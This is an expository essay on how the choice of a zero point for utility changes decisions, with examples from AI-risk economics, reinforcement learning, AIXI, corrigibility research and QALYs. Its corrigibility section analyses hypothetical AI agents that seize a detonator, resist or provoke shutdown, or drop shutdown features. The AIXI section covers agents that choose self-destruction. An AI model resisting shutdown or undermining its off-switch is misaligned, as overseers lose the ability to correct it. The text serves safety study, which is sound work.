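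Longer lives have no such limit. They add years with a utility of about ū, and extinction removes such years, so ū largely cancels. If a year of life were worth three years of consumption instead of six, the cut-off for γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 8.7% with growth alone, but only from 29% to 32% with longer lives. The discount rate matters more. When Jones lowers it far enough, halving the death rate makes the future about eleven times as valuable, and the acceptable risk is about 91% with γ at 2 or 3. Part of this effect comes from a larger population, since people die later while births continue at the same rate.

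### Subsistence as the zero

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also give death a utility of 0 but fix the constant in another way. Their utility function is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

where θ plays the role of Jones's γ. Growth economists often include the −1 because it makes the formula approach log C as θ approaches 1. It is another constant that makes no difference as long as nobody can die. With death at 0, however, it makes a consumption of 1 exactly as good as death. Growiec and Prettner therefore measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, below which people die.

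They compare 1.75% growth without an AI takeover to much faster growth after one, with some chance that the AI kills everyone immediately. If growth rises to 30% and the discount rate is 3%, the planner accepts a 45% risk of extinction with log utility, 0.28% with θ = 1.5 and about 0.001% with θ = 2. They prefer values of θ above 1 and conclude that a planner would avoid such an AI unless it was almost completely safe.

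These results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. The 47,000 looks like an amount in dollars, which would put subsistence at $1 a year. With θ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. At Jones's consumption figure of $40,000 a year, that is $17 million per year of life, compared with the $250,000 he derives from what people pay to avoid risks.

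If we reset the constant so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and keep the rest of the model, the acceptable risk with θ = 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 16%. With subsistence at $500 a year, it would be about 6%. The constant also affects how long a certain extinction must be delayed for the planner to accept the AI. Growiec and Prettner find that it must come at least 196 years after the takeover, but with Jones's value for a year of life, 63 years would be enough. In the log case, resetting the constant raises the acceptable risk only from 45% to 59%.

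Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust because they hold for many combinations of risk aversion, growth and discounting. All of these combinations use the same starting consumption, which determines the gap in utility between life today and death. Their finding that the planner would accept almost no risk therefore depends on a value of life far above what people's behaviour suggests.

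### A population of one

A forum post extending Jones's model makes the same kind of mistake with population size. It makes value proportional to the logarithm of the population so that the planner won't accept enormous risks for the sake of population growth. It then sets the starting population to 1 to simplify the algebra, on the grounds that utility functions can be shifted and scaled, but it leaves the utility of death at 0.

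A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the value of each year is log N, where N is the number of people, and everyone always has the same consumption. Without AI the population grows at 1% a year, and with AI at 2%. If the discount rate ρ is 4% and the population grows at a rate n from a starting value of N₀, the total value is

V = log(N₀)/ρ + n/ρ²

With eight billion people, log N₀ is 22.8 and the first term is 570. The second term is 6.25 without AI and 12.5 with it, so the planner should accept a risk of up to 1 − 576.25/582.5, or about 1%. With a population of 1, log N₀ and the first term are both 0, and the maximum acceptable risk rises to 1 − 6.25/12.5, or 50%.

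Dividing the population by eight billion subtracts 22.8 from the value of every year in which humanity survives. Extinction is still valued at 0, so today's world now has the same value as extinction. The planner then values survival only for future population growth. Because AI would double that growth, the planner is indifferent between forgoing AI and accepting a 50% chance of extinction to get it.

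Even the 1% depends on an assumption about extinction. Because log 1 is 0, a planner who counts people individually and gives extinction a value of 0 treats it as no worse than a world with one person alive. If the planner counts in billions, extinction becomes as good as a world of a billion people, and the acceptable risk rises to about 10%. The logarithm doesn't give a better value for extinction, because it falls towards minus infinity as the population approaches 0. A planner who took it literally would accept no risk of extinction.

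### Discounting for extinction

Many models also assign zero utility to extinction without ever mentioning it as an outcome. Some economists discount future well-being because humanity may not be there to enjoy it. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, gave this reason for its own discounting. If the risk of extinction is a constant m per year, humanity survives for t years with probability e^(−mt). Multiplying each year's utility by this probability has the same effect as raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + m.

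The method assumes that the years after extinction have a utility of 0. Suppose they have a utility of d instead. The expected utility of year t is then

e^(−mt)·u + (1 − e^(−mt))·d = d + e^(−mt)·(u − d)

The first d is the same for every policy, so it cancels. The planner has to discount u − d, the difference in utility between living in that year and being extinct.

If no available policy changes m, setting the utility of death to zero does not affect which policy ranks highest, even if zero is a poor choice. Growiec and Prettner add background risks such as pandemics and asteroids to their model and state that their results still hold, with a discount rate of ρ + m, as long as the decision about AI does not change m. Most climate models that compare consumption paths can also safely use zero, because the choice of path does not change m.

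It fails for policies that change the probability of extinction. Suppose the only reason to discount is a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, and consumption stays at today's level forever. The value of the future is then u/0.001. If a policy cut the risk to 0.09%, yearly utility could fall by a tenth without reducing that value. With log utility and ū = 6, utility can fall from 6 to 5.4, so humanity should be willing to give up as much as 45% of its consumption forever. With ū = 1, it should give up at most 10%, and with ū = 0, nothing.

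When γ is above 1 and the model has no constant, every year has negative utility. With γ = 2 and consumption at 1, each year has a utility of −1, and the future is worth −1/0.001 = −1,000. Doubling the risk of extinction would raise this to −500, so the planner would give up some consumption to make extinction more likely.

### Extinction as a large number of deaths

The value of a statistical life measures how much people want to avoid their own deaths. Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the death of 10% of the population, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people feel the two should count differently, and that counting them differently could lower the acceptable risks.

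Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, leaves future generations out of the main calculation entirely. The question here is how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. At the best level of spending,

s/(1 − s) = η·δ·V

where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the remaining risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. With a life worth $10 million and consumption of $56,000, V is about 180. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, which already implies spending nearly 2% of income.

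Jones then uses a fuller model in which there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years and spending could remove half of that risk. Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if a life is valued at $5 million, and rises to 29.5% if the planner also counts as many future people as are alive now. Counting them raises the value of survival but not that of extinction, which is correct because extinction would prevent those lives.

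These figures depend heavily on how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend was zero in a third of them, but the average was 8.1% of GDP. The case for spending much more on AI safety therefore does not depend on counting future generations or on valuing a year of life at $17 million.

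### Death as no more years of life

Another way to value death is to count years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this to ask when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. His model gives immediate death a utility of 0 because it brings no further years. Unlike the zero of consumption utility, this zero has a fixed meaning, at least for someone who cares only about how long they live.

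Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if all goes well. Launching it at once with a risk x of killing everyone increases life expectancy if (1 − x)·1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, x would have to be below about 33.3%.

Bostrom also allows for better lives by giving each year a quality weight. If life after the launch is twice as far above death as life now, the two cut-offs rise to 98.6% and 66.7%. The weights must be positive, so the model excludes people whose lives are now worse than death, who would gain from the launch whatever the risk.

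He then makes extra years less valuable the more of them a person already has. He does this with the same power function as Jones, but applies it to x, the total number of discounted, quality-adjusted years in a life:

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Bostrom takes γ = 0.26 from research in health economics. Because this is below 1, a life with no further years has a utility of 0 and every longer life has a positive utility, so the function needs no added constant. Adding one would not affect the comparison, because Bostrom applies the same function to the years lived before a failed launch and the years lived after a successful one, so the constant would cancel. Jones, by contrast, sets the utility of death separately from the utility function for consumption.

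The cut-off still depends heavily on γ. A γ of 0.26 lowers it from 97.1% to about 93%. If γ were 1 or more, immediate death would have a utility of minus infinity, and no immediate launch with any risk would be acceptable. Discounting at 3% a year has a larger effect than a γ of 0.26. Most of the extra 1,360 years then count for little, and the cut-off falls from 97.1% to 44% even without the power function.

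Waiting may also make the launch safer. Suppose the initial risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by 10% a year. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is about 8 months with no discounting of the future and 2.6 years with a 3% discount rate. The delay is so short because some people die of other causes in the meantime.

The zero in this model covers only the years of life that people now alive would lose. Bostrom deliberately restricts the paper to their interests and leaves future generations to later work. He notes in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. An AI certain to kill 20% of people would then count the same as one with a 20% chance of killing everyone.

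Someone who thinks extinction is worse than that must give it a negative value. Suppose the loss of future generations is as bad as losing another 10,000 years of life for each person now alive, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The go-or-never cut-off then falls from 97.1% to 1,360/11,400, or about 12%. In the example with a 20% risk and no discounting, the best delay grows from 8 months to about 24 years, when the risk has fallen to 1.6%.

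## Learning agents for which death counts as zero

Many learning agents in AI research value their own end at 0, as Bostrom's model values immediate death, often without their designers having chosen this. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, its environment returns an observation and a number called the reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent learns to choose actions that make its total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, so with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 the total is

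r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

If the process stops, the sum stops too, and all the time after the end counts as 0.

### Adding a constant to every reward

If the process never ends, adding c to every reward adds c + γ·c + γ²·c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the value of every state. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent moves round a loop of three states and earns 3 for one of the moves. With γ = 0.9, the states are worth 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. Adding 1 to every reward would raise each value by 10 but leave the differences between them unchanged, and only the differences guide an agent's choices.

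If the process ends after T steps, the same constant adds c·(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which is larger for longer episodes when c is positive. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is the shortest route. If we add 1 to each reward, every route scores 0 and the agent has no reason to reach the goal. If we add 2, each step earns 1 and the agent does best by never arriving. The constant is added only to steps before the end, so it shifts only one class and can change which policy is best when policies lead to episodes of different lengths.

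An agent's behaviour also depends on whether it can still collect reward after a failure. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained simulated robots to run forward. In the usual version of some of these tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, and nothing afterwards counts. In their version, a fall subtracts 10 from the reward and returns the robot to a starting position, where it continues to collect reward. Agents trained on the second version scored better on it than agents trained on the first. They did so by moving faster, and they fell more often. For an agent trained on the first version, a fall means losing all future reward, which is far more than 10 if the robot was running well.

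Adding a constant to every reward can make learning harder even in a process that never ends. Naik and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state, on a task where the agent accepts or rejects jobs for a limited number of servers. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. The best policy was the same in all five versions, but the standard method learned at very different rates. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, adding 8 to every reward raises every value by 800. An agent whose estimates start at 0 has to learn this offset separately for each action, and small errors in it can hide the differences between actions. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward solved the problem. Wan and colleagues found that several algorithms that use neural networks had the same weakness and that the same remedy worked.

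### Missing probability as death

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. It gives simpler environments more weight and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but theorists use it to study what very capable agents would do. Some of the programs AIXI considers eventually stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. This violates one of the assumptions under which the choice of which outcome has zero utility does not affect decisions.

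Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, where death means that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. Their Theorem 5 shows that adding a death state to any environment with missing probability doesn't change the value of any policy, provided that the agent can never leave this state and its reward there is always 0. The death state receives exactly the missing probability, so the probabilities add up to 1. The values stay the same because the only new terms in the sum are probabilities multiplied by 0. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, even though nobody specified that reward.

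Their next two theorems concern a version of the agent that knows its true environment. In both, one of its actions leads to certain death, so all of the probability is missing and the action has a value of 0. Some other action has a nonzero value.

- If rewards are never negative, the other action must have a positive value, so the agent does not choose certain death (Theorem 7).
- If rewards are always negative, every action that leaves a chance of survival has a negative value, so the agent chooses certain death (Theorem 8).

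Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 puts them between −1 and 0, so death, which still counts as 0, goes from the worst possible outcome to the best. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, compare this to a slot machine. A player should stay at a machine that always pays between $0 and $1, but walk away if it always pays between −$1 and $0. A player who could not leave would play both machines the same way.

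Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent built this way would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself until it became dangerous. They concede that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

### A safe reward of 1 or a risky reward of 2

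Theorems 7 and 8 are about certain death, but assigning death a value of zero also affects how much risk an agent accepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the process has a one-half chance of terminating before the reward is given. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

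An agent that always plays safe gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes the risk is still alive to collect its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on. Its expected total is

2·(1/2·1/2 + 1/4·1/4 + 1/8·1/8 + …) = 2·(1/3) = 2/3

The safe action is therefore better. (Mixing the two doesn't help, because the agent faces the same choice again after every step it survives.)

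Subtracting k from both rewards lowers the safe policy's value by k, because it collects every reward, but lowers the risky policy's value by only k/3, because the rewards it collects have a combined weight of a third. The two policies tie at k = 0.5, where 1 − k = (2 − k)/3, and the risky policy is better for any larger k. If the agent also receives −k at every step after death, the risky policy loses the other 2k/3, and the safe policy stays ahead by 1/3.

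| Subtracted from each reward | Safe policy | Risky policy, death at 0 | Risky policy, death shifted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | −2 | −0.33 | −2.33 |

An agent can become reckless well before it becomes suicidal. With 1 subtracted from every reward, the risky policy is still worth more than certain death, which is worth 0, so the agent risks death only for the reward. With 3 subtracted, it would choose certain death if that were available. An agent can also be reckless when none of its rewards is negative. If the risky action's original reward were 4 instead of 2, the action would be worth 4/3, and the agent would accept an even chance of death at every step.

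These calculations assume that the agent knows the risk. AIXI has to learn it, but it cannot observe its own death, the only event that would be strong evidence of a risky environment. Suppose an agent initially thinks its environment is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10% risk of death per step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the risky environment a probability of 11% and puts its chance of dying at the next step at 1.1%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of this chance tends to 0 along the path it actually takes, whatever the true risk. Because the reward of death is then multiplied by a probability close to 0, making death worse would do little to make such an agent more careful about risks it has survived many times. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

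### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may be a poor model that has run out of predictions. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next. The agent considers every probability distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations, and judges each policy by its lowest expected value under any of them, as Schipper's maxmin agent did.

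If the lowest possible reward is 0, every later reward in the worst continuation is 0, so each policy has the same value under the ignorance reading as under the death reading. In the two-action example, however, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. The missing probability has a total weight of 2/3, so the ignorance reading raises the value of the risky policy from 2/3 to 4/3. The value of the safe policy is still 1, so the agent now takes the risk.

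On this reading, subtracting a constant from every reward no longer affects the choice. If we subtract 3, the rewards become −2 and −1, and the worst continuation gives −2 at every step. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1.67, so the risky policy is still better by a third. Theorem 8 also fails. An action whose probability is all missing is as bad as the worst possible future, so an agent with negative rewards avoids it if a better action is available.

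Here the agent's choice depends on the lowest possible reward, not on the zero assigned to death. If a reward of 0 were possible in principle, even though neither action ever led to it, the risky policy would be worth 2/3 again and the agent would play safe. A designer would therefore have to justify the lowest possible reward instead of the reward for death. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and call their analysis exploratory. If the process really can end, the death reading is the natural one, and the designer should choose a value for death explicitly.

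### Imitating an expert

Practical systems have had the same problem. In adversarial imitation learning, one neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell an expert's actions from the learner's, and the learner earns reward by fooling it. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. One common reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that these methods gave the state after the end of an episode a reward of 0, usually implicitly. The learner therefore gains by prolonging the episode under the first formula and by ending it early under the second.

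Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from the first to the second, back to the first, to the second again, and then to the goal. The expert never takes the backward step, so a perfectly trained discriminator gives it a D of 0 and a reward of 0. The step from the first state to the second makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so its D is 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the learner's, so its D is 2/3. With base-10 logarithms, the rewards for these steps are 0.301 and 0.477. With γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards add up to 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the loop. The learner therefore earns more by going back and forth than by copying the expert exactly.

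Counting death as zero can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every step, so the reward carried no information about the expert. With a one-legged hopping robot, the learner still reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward is enough to teach a robot not to fall over. On tasks that required a robot arm to reach or push a block quickly, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

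Their solution was to let the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the end, as it does for every other state. Ending then becomes attractive if experts tend to finish quickly and unattractive if they tend to keep going. With this change, the arm learned its tasks. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), the remedy has practical drawbacks because it turns a task of finite length into an infinite one and requires extra code to add the new states.

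### Compensating an agent for being switched off

A designer can also deliberately shift the utility of one class of outcomes. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a powerful AI and a person ready to detonate explosives that would destroy it if it turns against humanity. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator first. To remove that reason, Armstrong adds a constant to the utility of every outcome in which the explosives go off, chosen so that the average utility is the same whether they go off or not. If the AI expects 10 without an explosion and 2 with one, the constant is 8. Changing the probability of an explosion then doesn't change the AI's expected utility, so it has nothing to gain from interfering. The constant depends on what the AI expects, so the designer has to calculate it separately for each history that could lead up to the event.

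*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies the same idea with a shutdown button. One utility function applies if nobody presses the button, and another, which rewards shutting down, applies if somebody does. The choice of zero for the second function makes no difference when the agent uses that function alone, but it matters once the agent combines it with the first. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed. The agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but either change reduces the value of normal operation to 9.

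| Utility of shutting down when asked | Leave the button alone | Make pressing less likely | Make pressing more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutdown has too low a utility, the agent resists it. If it has too high a utility, the agent tries to bring it about, perhaps by doing harm so that its programmers press the button. Only a value near 10 leaves it content to do neither. But a fixed value soon goes out of date. If the agent's prospects improved from 10 to 50, a compensation of 10 would be far too low. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction that depends on the agent's first action, a:

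f(a) = (expected normal utility if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody does)

Adding f(a) to the shutdown utility makes the expected value after each action the same whether or not somebody presses the button. The agent no longer has any incentive to change the probability of a press, and it still shuts down when somebody presses the button.

The main objection is that the agent also has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery. Making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would lower normal utility by 0.01, and leaving this feature out would lower shutdown utility by 1,000. The agent leaves it out, because f(a) rises by 1,000 to offset the loss. The correction cancels any effect an action has on the average value of shutdown, so it removes the incentive to keep shutdown working along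 with the incentive to interfere. Soares and colleagues consider this hard to repair because the cancellation is central to the method.

The correction also rewards a kind of self-deception. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The compensation then makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

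The details of the calculation also affect the agent's behavior. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers an agent that is compensated for what it would have earned after reaching the button. If a route that avoids the button is worth more, the agent takes it, so it allows itself to be shut down only when the detour would lose it reward. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds that compensation does not cancel any reward that the normal utility function itself gives for pressing or disabling the button.

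*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes causal indifference, a later version that avoids the main objection. The agent scores each plan twice, as if someone had set the button by hand to "not pressed" and then to "pressed", and adds the two scores. It cannot change the weight of either case. The loss of 1,000 now counts in full, so the agent accepts a loss of 0.01 to make the machinery stop on command. Setting the button by hand also gives no evidence about the coin, so the arm has no value.

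This version needs no compensating constant. Adding any number to the shutdown utilities adds the same number to every plan's score, so their zero can again be chosen freely, as it can for each state in Savage's framework. Their unit still matters, because if the penalty for failing to shut down is too small, the agent may still give up its ability to shut down in return for a large gain in normal operation. Carey and Everitt also note that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed, so people may not know when to press the button.

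## When value is multiplied by years lived or by people alive

If a designer adds a positive constant to each of a learning agent's rewards, the agent gains more from it the longer it runs. The same is true of any total that multiplies a score by a quantity. Suppose option a applies a score to nₐ units and option b to n_b units. Adding c to every unit's score changes the gap between the totals:

new gap = old gap + c·(nₐ − n_b)

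Health economists multiply a score by years of life, and many ethicists multiply one by the number of people. Adding a constant to the score doesn't affect the comparison between two options if both have the same number of years or people. If the numbers differ, the position of zero matters, because zero is the score at which one more year or person leaves the total unchanged. Death reduces the number of years and extinction reduces the number of people, so choices about survival depend on where the zero lies.

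### Years of life

Health services compare treatments in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Each year of life gets a score for the person's health, usually on a scale with full health at 1 and being dead at 0. The value of T years in health state Q is then

U(Q, T) = u(Q)·T

Suppose one treatment gives a patient ten years scored at 0.4 each, and another gives five years scored at 0.9 each. The table shows how the totals change if we add 0.3 to each yearly score.

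| Yearly scores | Ten years at 0.4 | Five years at 0.9 | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, dead at 0 | 4 | 4.5 | Five years |
| 0.3 added to years alive | 7 | 6 | Ten years |
| 0.3 added to all ten years, alive or dead | 7 | 7.5 | Five years |

Adding more than 0.1 to each year alive reverses the ranking. The last row keeps the original ranking because it also gives 0.3 to each of the five years after the earlier death, so both totals rise by 3. An analyst may therefore give being dead a score other than 0 only if the totals include the years each person spends dead up to a common date.

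Moving the zero also changes the priority of saving lives relative to improving them. Raising a patient's score from 0.4 to 0.9 for ten years gains 5 QALYs wherever the zero lies. Saving someone who would then live ten years at 0.4 gains 4 QALYs, or 7 if we add 0.3 to every year alive. When the Dutch university hospital Radboudumc announced *Setting Dead at Zero*, a paper by Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, it gave this effect on priorities as the reason to place "dead" carefully (Radboudumc, 2018).

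### The zero condition

Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998), in *The Zero-Condition*, showed what a person's preferences must be like for the QALY formula to represent them. They assumed that the person maximises expected utility and spends the rest of their life in one state of health. The formula then holds if and only if the person meets two conditions:

- Risk neutrality: in any given state of health, an uncertain lifetime is as good as a certain one of the same average length. A coin toss between 10 and 20 years, for example, is as good as 15 years.
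- The zero condition: all states of health are equally good if they last zero years.

Risk neutrality makes utility a straight line in T for each state of health, a(Q) + u(Q)·T, but allows the lines to start at different heights. The zero condition makes a(Q) the same for every state, and setting this common value to 0 gives the formula u(Q)·T. Miyamoto and colleagues consider the zero condition impossible to violate, because zero years of illness and zero years of health are the same outcome.

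Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still lets us choose any zero for U, the utility of a whole life, but we can't freely choose the zero for u(Q), the score per year. If we added 100 to every outcome's utility, so that U is 100 + u(Q)·T, no choice would change. But adding 0.3 to u(Q) adds 0.3·T to U, which is more for longer lives, so it can change choices.

A state of health has a score of 0 exactly when living longer in it is neither better nor worse for the person. If the score is negative, the person prefers a shorter time in that state, and health economists call the state "worse than dead". Multiplying the score by years lived matches this preference, because when the score is negative, more years give a lower total.

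The fixed zero does not depend on risk neutrality. Miyamoto and colleagues also derive a more general formula, u(Q)·W(T), in which W can be any increasing function of duration with W(0) = 0, so a person can value later years less. Under this formula, someone who avoids risk over duration when a state's score is positive must seek it when the score is negative. For example, if W is the square root of T and the score is 1, the person prefers eight years for certain (2.83) to a coin toss between 0 and 16 years (2 on average). If the score is −1, the same person prefers the coin toss, because −2 is better than −2.83.

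Some people's preferences fit neither formula. They would accept a short time in a very poor state of health but would rather die than spend many years in it. No single score for that state can represent this preference, because the score would have to be positive for short durations and negative for long ones.

### Measuring states better and worse than dead

Researchers often find the scores by a method called time trade-off. *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y* (Lipman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for EQ-5D, a widely used health questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. The respondent says how many years in full health, X, would be exactly as good as ten years in state Q. If X is 6, the score is 6/10, or 0.6.

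This question cannot produce a negative score. If Q is worse than dead, even zero years in full health are better than ten years in Q. Researchers then add ten years in full health to the start of the life that includes Q, and ask how many years in full health would be as good as the whole twenty. The score is

u(Q) = (X − 10)/10

A respondent who answers 4 would give up six years of full health to avoid the ten years in Q, so the score is −0.6. The lowest score the method allows is −1, for a respondent who would give up all ten years of full health.

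These formulas assume that people value later years as much as earlier ones. Lipman and colleagues show how to correct the scores when people do not. In their example, a respondent values the next six years at 0.40 and the next ten at 0.625, on a scale where the next twenty are worth 1. An answer of six years then gives a score of 0.40/0.625, or 0.64, instead of 0.6. The correction does not change which states score zero. If ten years in full health followed by ten in Q are as good as ten in full health alone, Q adds nothing, however much the person values later years.

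Survey answers about death are less reliable than the algebra. *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) cites a study in which more than 40% of respondents did not realise that a ten-year time trade-off implied a shorter life. Other respondents never rank any living state below death. In *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008) asked people aged 65 and over which of 16 states would be a life worth living. Only 26% clearly made choices of the kind the study's statistical model assumed, and at least 14% clearly did not. Varying the mix of these two groups moved the scores of the poorest states from one side of zero to the other.

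The sign of a score decides whether keeping someone alive counts as a benefit. *Estimating a Preference-Based Value Set for the Mental Health Quality of Life* scores 19.4% of all possible states below zero, with the worst at −0.741. Ten more years in that state would count as a loss of 7.41 QALYs. Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, objects that such scores come from the general public, while patients usually find their lives well worth living. This objection concerns whose preferences should set the zero, and it has force because that choice can change whether extra years count as a benefit.

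### Must being dead score zero?

Torrance and colleagues, who developed the time trade-off in 1972, wrote that they set being dead to 0 arbitrarily, for convenience. Sampson and colleagues argue that this zero is still only a convenience, because economic evaluations compare gains in QALYs, and a gain is a difference, which on an interval scale does not depend on where zero is. They would rather anchor the scale at some other state, such as unconsciousness or the worst state the questionnaire can describe, so that researchers need not ask about death in surveys. They accept that a dead person accumulates no QALYs, but say this is because there are no years to score.

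These claims conflict when treatments differ in how long patients live. Suppose the worst state scores −0.5 on the usual scale, and we set it to 0 while leaving full health at 1. A score of 0.4 becomes 0.6, and 0.9 becomes 0.93. On the usual scale, ten years at 0.4 give 4 QALYs, fewer than the 4.5 from five years at 0.9. On the new scale, the ten years give 6 QALYs and the five years give 4.67, so the longer life ranks higher. To restore the original ranking, we would have to credit the patient who dies earlier with a third of a QALY for each of the five years spent dead, but Sampson and colleagues hold that those years yield nothing.

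Sampson and colleagues' argument does work for treatments after which patients live equally long. *Happy with Your Capabilities?* describes an index of well-being that sets the worst state at 0 and leaves out being dead. Such an index can compare two ways of spending the same ten years, but not five good years with ten poor ones. Sampson and colleagues are also right that a survey need not mention death to find the zero. Researchers could look for a state in which people do not care how long they live. That state, perhaps unconsciousness, would score 0 because it is as good as being dead.

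Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier defend the usual practice on the ground that a model that multiplies quality by time needs a state whose duration makes no difference, and that only being dead qualifies. They also gave a numerical argument, which Schneider (2020), in *Setting Dead at Zero?*, disputes. Alice is indifferent between two lives, each worth 17 QALYs:

- ten years in full health, then ten years at 0.7
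- fifteen years in full health, then five years at 0.4

Roudijk and colleagues added two years to the time in each state and got 20.4 for the first life and 19.8 for the second, so Alice was no longer indifferent between them. They concluded that the model does not allow the zero to be chosen freely. Schneider replies that they left out the states in which Alice spends no time. The first life also contains zero years at 0.4, and the second contains zero years at 0.7. These zeros must also become 2, which gives both lives a score of 21.2.

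Schneider's correction is sound, but it does not show that the zero of the quality score can be set anywhere without affecting decisions. Both of Alice's lives last 20 years, so adding 0.3 to every yearly score would add 6 to each life's total and leave the difference between them unchanged. The choice of zero affects the comparison only when one life is longer than the other.

Schneider also answers an argument from an early edition of a standard textbook that any score other than 0 for being dead would produce an infinite stream of numbers, one for each year after death. Schneider replies that every treatment leads to the same stream once all the patients have died, so the stream cancels when we compare treatments year by year. This is correct, and the last row of the table above uses this method. It recommends the same treatments as counting only the years people live, which requires a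 score of 0 for being dead. An analyst who counts every year can choose another number if they shift all the other scores by the same amount.

Another argument for scoring death at zero is that the dead experience nothing. Schneider points out that the scores represent preferences, not experiences, and that people have different ideas of death. One survey respondent wanted to give death two values on a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 for "dead in heaven" and 0 for "dead in hell". For such a person, the QALY model is missing an outcome. Jakubczyk (2022) raises a separate problem in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, accepting the zero for each individual but denying that it makes different people's scores comparable.

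Langley, McKenna and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement, modeling and QALYs*, reject QALYs altogether. They argue that a score can be multiplied by time only if it has a true zero with nothing below it, whereas EQ-5D scores go down to −0.59. Multiplication needs a fixed zero, but it also works with negative numbers. An account that loses €50 a month loses €500 in ten months. Their stronger objection is that answers to five questions about symptoms only rank states of health. Time trade-off collects more than a ranking, but its numbers are only as reliable as people's answers about death.

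### Numbers of people

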